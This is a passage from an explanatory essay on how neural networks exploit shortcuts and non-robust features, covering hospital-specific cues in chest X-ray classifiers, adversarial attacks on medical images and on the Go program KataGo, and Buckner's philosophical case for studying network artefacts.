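|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

At each hospital separately, the network trained on data from both did no better than the one trained there alone, even though its pooled AUC of 0.931 looks like a big improvement from extra data. The pooled AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of those pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so a network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the X-ray and gave every patient the pneumonia rate of their hospital, and it scored 0.861.

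They then built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. So the network relied more on which hospital a patient came from when that was a better predictor of pneumonia.

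The rise on the pooled test is better established than the fall in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays also had the best Indiana score in the first table, so the shortcut mainly made the network look better than it was and did not stop it from learning real signs of disease.

To find the shortcut, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

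Another network could always tell whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. People can easily see that reversal, so a pattern can go unidentified simply because nobody has looked for it.

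### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of people with COVID-19, and many of them trained detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the two collections then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. It had 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones, all from NIH.

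Networks trained on this dataset did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse outside their own dataset, even though their positive and negative examples came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also appeared when networks were tested only on infections that a radiologist had noted on the X-ray, so it is unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

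DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, the edges of the picture and the shoulders. An image generator trained to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones clouded the lungs, as the disease does, and also changed the markers and borders. Finally, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the first and raised them about a million-fold for the second. Those numbers come from a single pair, but swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

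Testing at an outside hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative pictures in similar ways in both datasets, so a network could use position in either one. DeGrave and colleagues therefore suspect that shortcuts also account for some of the performance that remained when the network was tested on pictures from Spain. Zech and colleagues describe a likely case of the same kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then score well at any hospital where treated patients have the tube, but miss new patients who haven't been treated and still need the diagnosis.

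The COVID-19 networks probably did little harm. In an account by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), DeGrave said clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent". But at least one detector, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

Careful data collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found both differences in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, and neither in the three collections that medical professionals curated.

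### Beer, beans and knees

A 2024 study by Hill, Koback and Schilling is a direct warning to scientists who want to use networks for discovery. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the researchers trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Their paper reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Neither figure is high, but both are better than guessing, even though nobody thinks that eating beans visibly changes the knee.

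The researchers attribute the predictions to confounding factors such as the clinic and the X-ray equipment. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove such cues had little success, because a network that could no longer use one cue learned another that it had not used before.

If people near one clinic eat more refried beans, a network that recognises the clinic from a knee image will predict who eats them better than chance, including for new patients from the same clinics. But it would be wrong to conclude that the pattern is in the knee. A hidden pattern that predicts a label is evidence of some connection between the image and the label, but that connection may be due to the clinic, the camera or the patient's age. The retinal study is more convincing than a high AUC alone because it named differences between men's and women's eyes and then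 checked them in new photographs.

Testing models on independent data is still uncommon in knee research. The review *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* found that only nine studies (27%) had done so. Models tested this way had consistently lower AUCs than models tested on data from their own source. Many of the studies used the same Osteoarthritis Initiative images from which it had appeared possible to predict who drinks beer.

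### People with a reason to alter medical images

Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, examined deliberate attempts to make medical networks fail, as opposed to the unintended failures that shortcuts cause. They attacked classifiers from three areas of medicine, with and without access to the networks' inner workings, and report that the attacks were highly successful in every case. They also argue that medicine may be unusually vulnerable because its payment system rewards fraud.

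Suppose an insurer pays for an operation only if its software finds disease in the patient's scan. A clinic could add a faint adversarial pattern to a healthy patient's scan so that the software finds disease. It could also submit a different patient's scan, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The adversarial pattern is more useful when a person might also look at the scan, because the altered scan still shows the right patient and looks unremarkable.

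Finlayson and Kohane attacked classifiers they had chosen as representative, so they showed that opportunity and motive exist, but not how often anyone would act on them. The risk also depends on who handles the files. A hospital that runs a network on scans from its own machines gives outsiders less opportunity than an insurer that accepts files from clinics it pays.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes a comparison by Ma and colleagues, who found medical images significantly more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than ordinary photographs. They suggested that this is because medical images contain complex, fine detail, and because researchers usually adapt networks designed for everyday photographs, which may be larger than the medical task needs. If the fine detail is the main reason, making a network robust could mean giving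 up some of that detail, whereas an oversized network could in principle be replaced without losing anything.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo is a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself, and enthusiasts and professionals have used it for practice and analysis since 2019. The more future positions it examines before each move, the better it plays, and with about 4,000 per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

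In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and it could only make legal moves in the games. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, though it loses to human amateurs.

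Broadly, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs without training against them, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

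KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. Wang and colleagues found that the original adversary then won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But the adversary won again after being trained further, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network evaluates the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudges large rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024) adds a result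 for the December 2023 version at a higher search setting.

| Program and defence | Adversary | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 version, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 version, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
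| December 2023, more such training | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such training | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Adversaries' win rates were mostly lower than against the undefended program, and the newly trained adversary nearly always lost once the program searched more deeply. But each defended program still lost often to at least one adversary. The transformer's losses are evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its misjudgements.

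They also trained an adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move without using a ring. Stopping a known attack took little computing, but finding new ones to train against took much more. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

The adversary reaches these positions through ordinary play, not by slightly changing a position KataGo has already judged, so they aren't adversarial examples in the sense used for images. The case is still relevant to hidden patterns, because KataGo's way of judging whether stones are safe had worked in millions of games and nobody knew what it was. Wang and colleagues report no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in three years of heavy public use, before an opponent trained to look for it did.

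### How a shortcut differs from a non-robust feature

A shortcut fails when conditions change, for example at a new hospital, while a non-robust feature fails when someone alters the input within an allowed budget. The two tests are independent, so a useful feature can fail either, both or neither. Here is how that might look for a network that detects pneumonia:

| | A small alteration can't reverse it | A small alteration can reverse it |
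|---|---|---|
| **Still predicts pneumonia at other hospitals** | Dense clouding across much of a lung | A faint lung texture that accompanies the disease everywhere |
| **Stops predicting it at other hospitals** | A metal side marker | A slight difference in sharpness between two collections |

People who want to keep non-robust features have in mind features like the hypothetical faint texture, while their opponents fear features like the slight difference in sharpness. Both would help a network on its original test set and be hard for a radiologist to notice, and an attacker could reverse either one. Researchers can tell them apart only with pictures from new sources or knowledge of how hospitals made the pictures.

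Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the conditions in which it is expected to work. The chest tube predicts a collapsed lung at every hospital, so it passes an ordinary test on data from other hospitals and fails only among untreated patients. KataGo's judgement of rings also looks like a shortcut by this definition, because it works in the positions that normal games produce but fails in unusual ones, which an opponent can create on purpose. Someone who wanted a COVID-19 diagnosis could likewise exploit an X-ray shortcut by changing the side marker, a visible edit that would probably not make a radiologist suspicious.

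### Which failures robust training would have prevented

Neither Zech and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues trained a network adversarially, so we have to infer from the cues how adversarial training would affect the shortcuts they found. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can't erase a metal token, move a patient's shoulders or undo a black-and-white reversal, so a network trained to withstand such changes could still use all of these cues. It might stop using faint traces of image compression or small differences in sharpness, but the Dartmouth experience suggests that it would often use another cue instead.

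Robust training could make a classifier rely more on a shortcut, because it favours patterns that small changes can't easily disrupt, whether or not they are related to disease. In the model by Tsipras and colleagues, suppose the one strong measurement is a side marker and the 900 weak ones are faint signs of disease throughout the lungs. Adversarial training discards the weak measurements, so the classifier relies on the marker and scores 95%. At a new hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, it would score 50%, while a classifier that used the lung signs would still score 99.9%. Adversarial training would help instead if the strong measurement were clouding in the lung and the weak ones were traces of the scanner.

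Better data is a more direct remedy for shortcuts. When Zech and colleagues balanced the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. That remedy isn't available when every positive picture comes from one source and every negative picture from another. Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, told the Allen School that techniques for weakening associations between source and diagnosis don't work when the association is perfect.

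Adversarial training is designed to prevent the attacks that Finlayson and Kohane describe, and it would probably have stopped many of them. Results on ordinary photographs suggest it would not have stopped them all, since an attacker can still fool the most robust CIFAR-10 network on about a quarter of the test pictures. It also offers no protection against edits larger than the limit set in training, such as a changed marker.

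In Go, KataGo's developers trained it on the attack, which protected it against the particular adversary they had seen. The usual argument against robustness is weak here, since Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict in Go between playing well on average and withstanding attacks. A program that judged rings correctly would be a better player. They did accept some loss of ordinary strength to make room for more games against adversaries, but that loss came from limited training, not from giving up a useful pattern. However, the defence didn't generalise. People find the different versions of the ring attack about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo networks that had learned to handle one version still lost to the next.

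## Whether features people cannot interpret are fit for science

Zech and colleagues traced part of their network's success to a metal token, which anyone can recognise in an X-ray. A feature that people cannot interpret is harder to check, because scientists may know that it predicts a label without knowing whether it comes from the patient, the scanner or the network. Buckner argues that scientists should not discard all such features, but should find out where they come from before relying on them.

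### Buckner's argument

His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Networks respond to features that an adversarial change can reverse, and some of these features predict the correct label on new pictures.
2. A feature that predicts labels on new pictures isn't random noise.
3. It still might not be a pattern in the thing under study, because it could be an artefact.
4. An artefact can carry information that scientists may not be able to get in any other way.
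5. Until people know how an artefact arises, it can easily lead them to false conclusions.
6. So discarding every non-robust feature has a cost, and using them naively has a danger.

He concludes that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that networks produce. His main contribution is to raise the possibility of artefacts, because both sides had argued as if a feature must be either noise or a real pattern.

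This conclusion doesn't imply that any particular feature is worth keeping. How much is lost by discarding one depends on whether other features supply the same information, and on CIFAR-10 they mostly do. Buckner uses examples from other instruments to make it plausible that networks produce artefacts with information unavailable elsewhere, but so far this is only a possibility.

### Artefacts whose origin is known

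One example is the Doppler shift. Suppose a train passes at 30 metres per second with its horn sounding at 400 hertz, and sound travels at 340 metres per second. A person beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 hertz as it leaves, and might conclude that the horn itself changes pitch. Someone who knows the cause can use the same two pitches to work out the train's speed:

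$$v=c\,\frac{f_1-f_2}{f_1+f_2}=340\times\frac{439-368}{439+368}\approx 30.$$

The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to machine learning, because it comes from processing a signal. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the first n waves add up to

$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin((2k-1)x)}{2k-1}.$$

Just after the upward jump at x = 0, the sum rises above 1 before it settles down. Its first peak is at x = π/(2n), and as n grows, the height of that peak approaches

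$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi}\frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt\approx 1.179.$$

The jump has a height of 2, so the excess of 0.179 is about 9% of it. Buckner illustrates the effect with 5 and 125 waves:

| Waves added | Height of first peak (true value 1) | Overshoot as a share of the jump | Distance from jump to peak, as a share of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 13.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.182 | 9.1% | 5% |
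| 25 | 1.179 | 9.0% | 1% |
| 125 | 1.179 | 8.9% | 0.2% |

Adding waves moves the peak closer to the jump but soon stops reducing the peak's height. With 125 waves, the peak locates the jump to within 0.2% of a cycle but overstates the signal's value by 18%. In Buckner's imagined analysis of a heart's electrical signal, the overshoot might help to time the beats, but someone who calibrated a pacemaker using the voltage at the overshoot could make a serious mistake. Averaging the successive sums removes the overshoot but also makes the jump less steep.

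In both examples, people can use the artefact as evidence because they have a theory of it. In the longer preprint, Buckner adds a case where the artefact arises inside the observer. When he lived in Germany, he had visual migraines, with jagged shapes spreading across his field of view, only when he cycled through a particular forest in bright sun. The shapes predicted the forest perfectly, though his brain produced them in response to flickering light. A network might also respond to something real in a picture by producing a pattern that isn't in the picture, and that pattern could still predict the label.

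Early image generators similarly left faint checkerboards in their pictures, which could help expose the pictures as fakes. Researchers traced the checkerboards to an interaction between the data and the stride, which is how far the network moves from one overlapping patch to the next as it builds a picture. They could then predict and reduce the pattern.

### Colours that only some eyes can distinguish

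Buckner warns against treating every pattern that people can't see as an artefact, using colour vision as an example. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, so their eyes reduce light to three numbers. Two mixtures of wavelengths that produce the same three numbers look identical to them. Tetrachromats, which include many animals and a few people, have a fourth kind, so they can tell some of these mixtures apart. Plumage that looks dull to most people may therefore be striking to a bird choosing a mate.

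The bird example is a good warning, but people accept the bird's extra colours as real partly because they have other evidence. A spectrometer can measure the difference between the two mixtures, and that difference helps explain the birds' behaviour. Few of the patterns that networks use have passed a comparable check. The example shows that a pattern can be real and invisible to people, but not how often this is true of non-robust features.

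"Artefact" is also hard to define. If an artefact is whatever arises when an instrument interacts with the world, then colour is one too, since it depends on the receptors as well as the light. If an artefact is instead an unwanted pattern, then what counts as one depends on the researcher's purpose, as Buckner acknowledges. The X-ray settings that Lotter found to influence predictions of race are a nuisance to someone diagnosing pneumonia but evidence to someone studying whether hospitals treat groups of patients differently. It may be more useful to ask what a feature indicates, and under which conditions, than whether it is an artefact.

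### Green, grue and evolution

Buckner connects the dispute to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. If t is the start of 2050, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds in 2051.

The date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it, because whether a word needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because they have long used it in classifying and reasoning, which might be a historical accident.

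W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that evolution shaped people to notice some similarities and not others, because tracking those helped their ancestors survive. That gives some justification for starting an inquiry with features that seem natural. But Quine also expected mature sciences to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity" and keep whichever features made their theories succeed. Non-robust features are unnatural in his sense, because adversarial changes by definition leave people's judgements unchanged. Buckner suggests that networks could give science a different starting point, less constrained by what evolution fitted people to perceive.

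Quine's argument gives a reason to trust natural features but no reason to reject others, so it permits the use of features people can't interpret without supporting any of them. The case for using them has to come from successful predictions, but Goodman's puzzle applies there too, because predictions based on "grue" are all correct until t. Testing a network on new pictures from the same source as its training pictures is like examining more emeralds before t, while testing it at another hospital is closer to waiting until 2051 to examine them.

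Networks have something like an evolutionary history, since engineers keep the designs that do well on new data. That is some reason to trust the features that successful designs pick up. But much of the selection in image recognition used labels that people supplied, so it gives little reason to trust those features for biopsies or proteins. People's sense of similarity has the same limitation. Buckner sees little reason to think that evolution prepared human minds for fields such as protein folding or quantum physics.

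The history of science also gives the argument only partial support, because it offers a precedent for features people cannot perceive but hardly for features they cannot understand. Zoologists class whales with mammals although they look like fish, and physicists describe light by wavelength instead of by colour. These categories depart from what people notice, but people can still define, measure and teach them.

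### Where the experiments are weaker than Buckner's summary

Buckner writes that a network trained only on adversarial examples could "reliably" label natural pictures. In the original experiment and later runs, such networks correctly labeled between about 22% and 63% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Even 22% is better than guessing, which is enough for the argument's first step, but scientists would not normally call an instrument with that accuracy reliable.

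He also reports that accuracy on natural pictures fell by about ten points when Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training set. But it also fell by nearly eight points with pictures rebuilt in the same way from an ordinary network, which should have kept those features. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the rebuilding, and only about two points from removing the features.

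The claims are strongest in the preprint, which presents as unavoidable the conclusion that the features behind adversarial vulnerability are not just noise or quirks of one training set. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial examples do depend on such quirks. The argument still holds, because it requires only that some non-robust features are predictive.

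Buckner also mistakenly describes Goh's ensembles as robust, which affects his suggestion that mature science might keep them. Goh constructed them as examples of features that are useful but easy to attack. Science may still want them, but models that use them would remain vulnerable.

### A taxonomy of features

Buckner's first remedy is to sort features by whether they predict anything, then by whether people can interpret them, and finally by whether they are artefacts or patterns in the data. He treats "interpretable" as equivalent to "robust", which would misclassify features that are easy to point out but also easy to erase, as the darker area around the optic disc in men's eyes may be. The last division is the hardest to make because it requires knowing where the features come from, and scientists lack that knowledge.

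The more practical part of the proposal is to find out which designs, settings and data produce which features, as researchers did for the checkerboards. Nakkiran's black-and-white pictures are a small example, because stopping training early was enough to remove the fragility.

### Triangulation

The second remedy comes from sociology, where no single survey method is fully trustworthy. Researchers ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps recurring. Buckner similarly proposes training many different models on the same data and treating features that appear in all of them as less likely to be artefacts.

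Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a feature is real if the models can go wrong independently. Suppose a feature is as likely to be real as not, and a model has an 80% chance of showing it if it is real and a 20% chance if it is an artefact. If three independent models all show it, the odds that it is real are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the three models always give the same result, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one model.

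Training on the same data makes shared mistakes likely. The simpler networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 had the same problem as the complex ones, because the giveaway differences were in the X-rays. What agreement rules out depends on what the researcher has varied:

| What differs between the models | What agreement counts against | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
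| Random starting point | A quirk of one network | Shared design, training method or data |
| Network design | An artefact of one design | Shared training method or data |
| Training method | An artefact of one way of learning | Shared data |
| Hospital or camera | A trace of one site or machine | Habits common to all the sites |

By this standard, the non-robust features in CIFAR-10 have a mixed record. Networks of several designs learned them, and the features still helped on a newer collection of pictures. But in tests by Li and colleagues, the features were much less useful when networks learned without labels.

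Disagreement between models is harder to interpret than agreement, because one model may detect a real feature that the others miss. If a tetrachromat saw two colours in a feather where three people with ordinary colour vision saw one, the majority would be wrong. Comparing methods can therefore raise confidence in a feature that many of them find, but it is a poor reason to discard a feature that only one finds.

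Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a further obstacle. When scientists triangulate with mathematical models, they take several that predict the same result, look for a property they share and ask what it corresponds to in the world. Many climate models, for instance, include warming caused by greenhouse gases, which supports the view that these gases matter to the real climate. Machine-learning researchers more often test one model under many conditions. If they have several, they typically merge them to improve accuracy and don't study what the models share, which is difficult anyway because the models are opaque. Two networks could agree on every label while using different features.

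The experiments with mislabelled pictures get around this in part, because they can show that two networks share useful features that nobody can describe.

### Explanations that people cannot grasp

For his third remedy, Buckner draws on philosophers who hold that an explanation can be good in several ways. It can be easy to grasp, precise, factually accurate, insensitive to background conditions and well connected to other theories. A feature that nobody understands might be precise or accurate enough to make up for being unintelligible.

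That remedy could work for some features, but the list helps inscrutable ones less than it seems to. It is difficult to connect a feature to other theories if nobody can say what the feature is. Faint patterns may also depend on the camera, which would make them sensitive to background conditions. The remaining qualities on the list are mostly precision and accuracy, which an inscrutable feature can show mainly by predicting well, so the remedy risks calling good prediction an explanation.

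The preprint's third remedy is to look for causes. Buckner points out that taking migraine medication would change the shapes he saw but nothing in the forest. If scientists could produce an intended fold by altering a protein's interaction fingerprint, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is more than an artefact. Scientists have since designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, which is similar evidence, though it concerns binding rather than folding.

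Buckner accepts that this test may be too strict for some sciences. Many good signs are effects of what they indicate. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, and editing a photograph of a retina doesn't change the patient's sex. For signs like these, scientists would have to change what the sign indicates and see whether the sign changes too, which they often cannot do.

### Errors that no person would make

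Work on the ethics of medical AI has also taken up Buckner's call for a theory of artefacts. In *Trustworthy AI*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a "strange error" as one that people would find wildly wrong and that results from a change they would miss or think irrelevant. Their best-known example is the panda labelled "gibbon". Strange errors don't require an attacker. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that its makers selected because networks get them badly wrong.

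Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that a good record isn't enough to justify belief in a model's answer. Suppose an oncologist judges 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and a model judges 990 correctly. If only reliability counted, the model's answer would always be better justified when the two disagree. Rathkopf and Heinrichs counter with an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which Roger recognises pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks that such a strange mistake should lower our confidence in Roger's other answers about cubes.

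They are right that the kind of error matters, but in principle a comparison of harm can still account for it. The oncologist makes 50 mistakes and the model 10, so the model does more harm only if its average mistake is over five times as harmful as the oncologist's. The main difficulty is estimating the harm of errors nobody has seen yet. Absurd errors are also not necessarily the most harmful. Their example, a diagnosis of meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour, may at least lead to further tests, while a plausible "nothing wrong" may not.

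The objection is weaker for scientific discovery. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that an error can be radical when there are only two possible answers, as when a network predicts a person's sex from an image of their retina. And if people cannot see the right answer in the image, a mistake will not look absurd to them.

They also consider accepting only models whose answers are always close enough to the truth, on a scale based on scientists' judgements of similarity. No finite set of tests could confirm that a model meets this condition, and enforcing it would almost certainly exclude some accurate models in favour of less accurate ones. They conclude that medicine will have to tolerate strange errors without the kind of theory Buckner wants.

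A blogger at HLRS, Stuttgart's high-performance computing centre, replies in *The strangest error* that no such theory is possible. It would have to predict a network's artefacts without running the network, which the blogger thinks would require solving Goodman's puzzle. That may rule out a complete theory, but partial theories already exist that didn't require solving the puzzle. Mathematicians can calculate the Gibbs overshoot in advance, and Stevinson and colleagues calculated effective attacks on their toy network from the way it stored its classes.

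### Which kind of robustness science needs

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay roughly stable, and a modifier, which changes within some range. In these terms, the modifier is an attacker's changes for non-robust features and new conditions, such as a different scanner, for shortcuts. They note that adversarial attacks may be crucial for self-driving cars and irrelevant to an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. A scientist whose data nobody tampers with has much more reason to worry about a change of scanner than about an attacker.

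Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that a very strict demand for robustness would exclude familiar features along with strange ones. Suppose we trust a classifier's answer "2" only if, whenever it labels a picture "2", it gives the same label to every realistic picture within a distance ε. Suppose also that a series of realistic pictures leads from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 3, each less than ε from the one before. The classifier labels the first picture "2", so it must label the next one "2", and so on until it labels the 3 a "2". An answer can therefore meet the demand only if the classifier gives it to every picture in the series or to none of them.

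In his main theorem, Hornischer derives a similar result from four general principles without assuming such a series, so the theorem doesn't depend on every picture in the series being realistic. He finds a probabilistic notion of robustness more promising. The definition that Ilyas and colleagues use also avoids the problem, because it requires a feature to withstand attack only on average. So a scientist can reasonably prefer features that are usually stable, but can't insist that no small change ever reverse a classifier's answer.

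### Connecting a model to the world

A model can predict a phenomenon well without helping anyone understand it. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that the model's opacity matters less.

Her comparison is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the player moves it to the nearest free square. The board ends up segregated. The rule is transparent, but by itself it explains only how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Explaining segregation in actual cities took evidence about why people move, and researchers provided some only years later.

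Sullivan then compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. The other predicts from dating-site photographs whether people describe themselves as gay, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when given five pictures of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also tracked grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones. In her view, the first network can help people understand its subject, but the second can't yet.

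This fits the retina case well. The network's accuracy showed that photographs contain information about sex, and Delavari and colleagues reduced the link uncertainty by naming differences and checking them in new photographs. But opacity may matter more for non-robust features than for Sullivan's melanoma example. The medical evidence about moles concerns what doctors can see, so it doesn't cover faint patterns that only the network can detect. Finding out whether the network relies on such patterns takes some knowledge of its features.

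Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, takes up Sullivan's comparison with toy models and discusses networks as phenomenological models, which describe how measured quantities vary but not why. Omori's law, for example, describes how aftershocks become rarer after an earthquake, and scientists can use it without knowing the mechanism. But anybody can count the quantities in Omori's law, which isn't true of a non-robust feature.

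### Finding a hypothesis and justifying one

Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that much of the worry about opacity disappears once we separate how scientists arrive at a claim from how they justify it. Scientists can use a network to decide where to look, and if other evidence then establishes the result, they don't need to know how the network worked.

His clearest case is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a number called a knot's signature was related to certain geometric measurements of the knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from those measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input and found that three mattered most. From these they defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and proposed a formula.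 After constructing knots that violated it, they revised the formula and proved that, for some constant c,

$$\lvert 2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)\rvert\;\le\;c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The proof would be equally good wherever the idea had come from.

In Duede's other case, a network predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared the network's output with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede presents this as an improvement in theory. Others have since disputed the aftershock result, so it is a weaker example than the theorem, which anyone can check.

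Both cases had an advantage that image analysis lacks. The inputs to the knot network were quantities that mathematicians had already named, so finding the three most important ones immediately gave them concepts they could reason about. Researchers may learn nothing from finding the most important pixels in an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues showed that X-rays contain information about patients' recorded race but could not isolate the feature responsible.

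Duede's distinction also needs a refinement, because an opaque network can justify some claims directly. For the retina, the evidence required differs from claim to claim:

| Claim | What could justify it | Must anyone understand the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina contain information about sex | Accuracy on photographs from other hospitals | No |
| This patient is male | Known error rates for similar patients and cameras | No, though unusual errors remain possible |
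| Men's and women's eyes differ | The same accuracy, after ruling out differences in how staff take the photographs | Not fully, but it helps in ruling these out |
| Men's retinal blood vessels are longer | Measurements of vessels in new photographs | Yes |

Duede holds that most disciplines require more than success on test data to justify a claim. That standard seems right for claims about causes and mechanisms, but too strict for the claim that a photograph contains information, which is a claim about prediction.

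How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what happens if it is false. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater risk requires stronger evidence connecting a model to the world and more transparency about how the model works. A biologist who follows a network's false lead and looks for traces of beer in the knee loses some time. A doctor who treats patients based on the same kind of pattern needs to know much more about where it comes from.

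## Arguments for removing, keeping or separating the vulnerable features

Making a network more robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the added robustness helps only when somebody attacks it. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on where the network is used. Given the same two models, a biologist exploring an archive could reasonably choose the more accurate one, while a company screening uploads could reasonably choose the more robust one.

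### When a robust model makes fewer mistakes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a standard model classifies 95% of unaltered inputs correctly and none of the attacked ones, while a robust model manages 85% and 55%. If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the error rates are

$$\text{standard: }\;0.05(1-q)+q,\qquad\quad \text{robust: }\;0.15(1-q)+0.45\,q.$$

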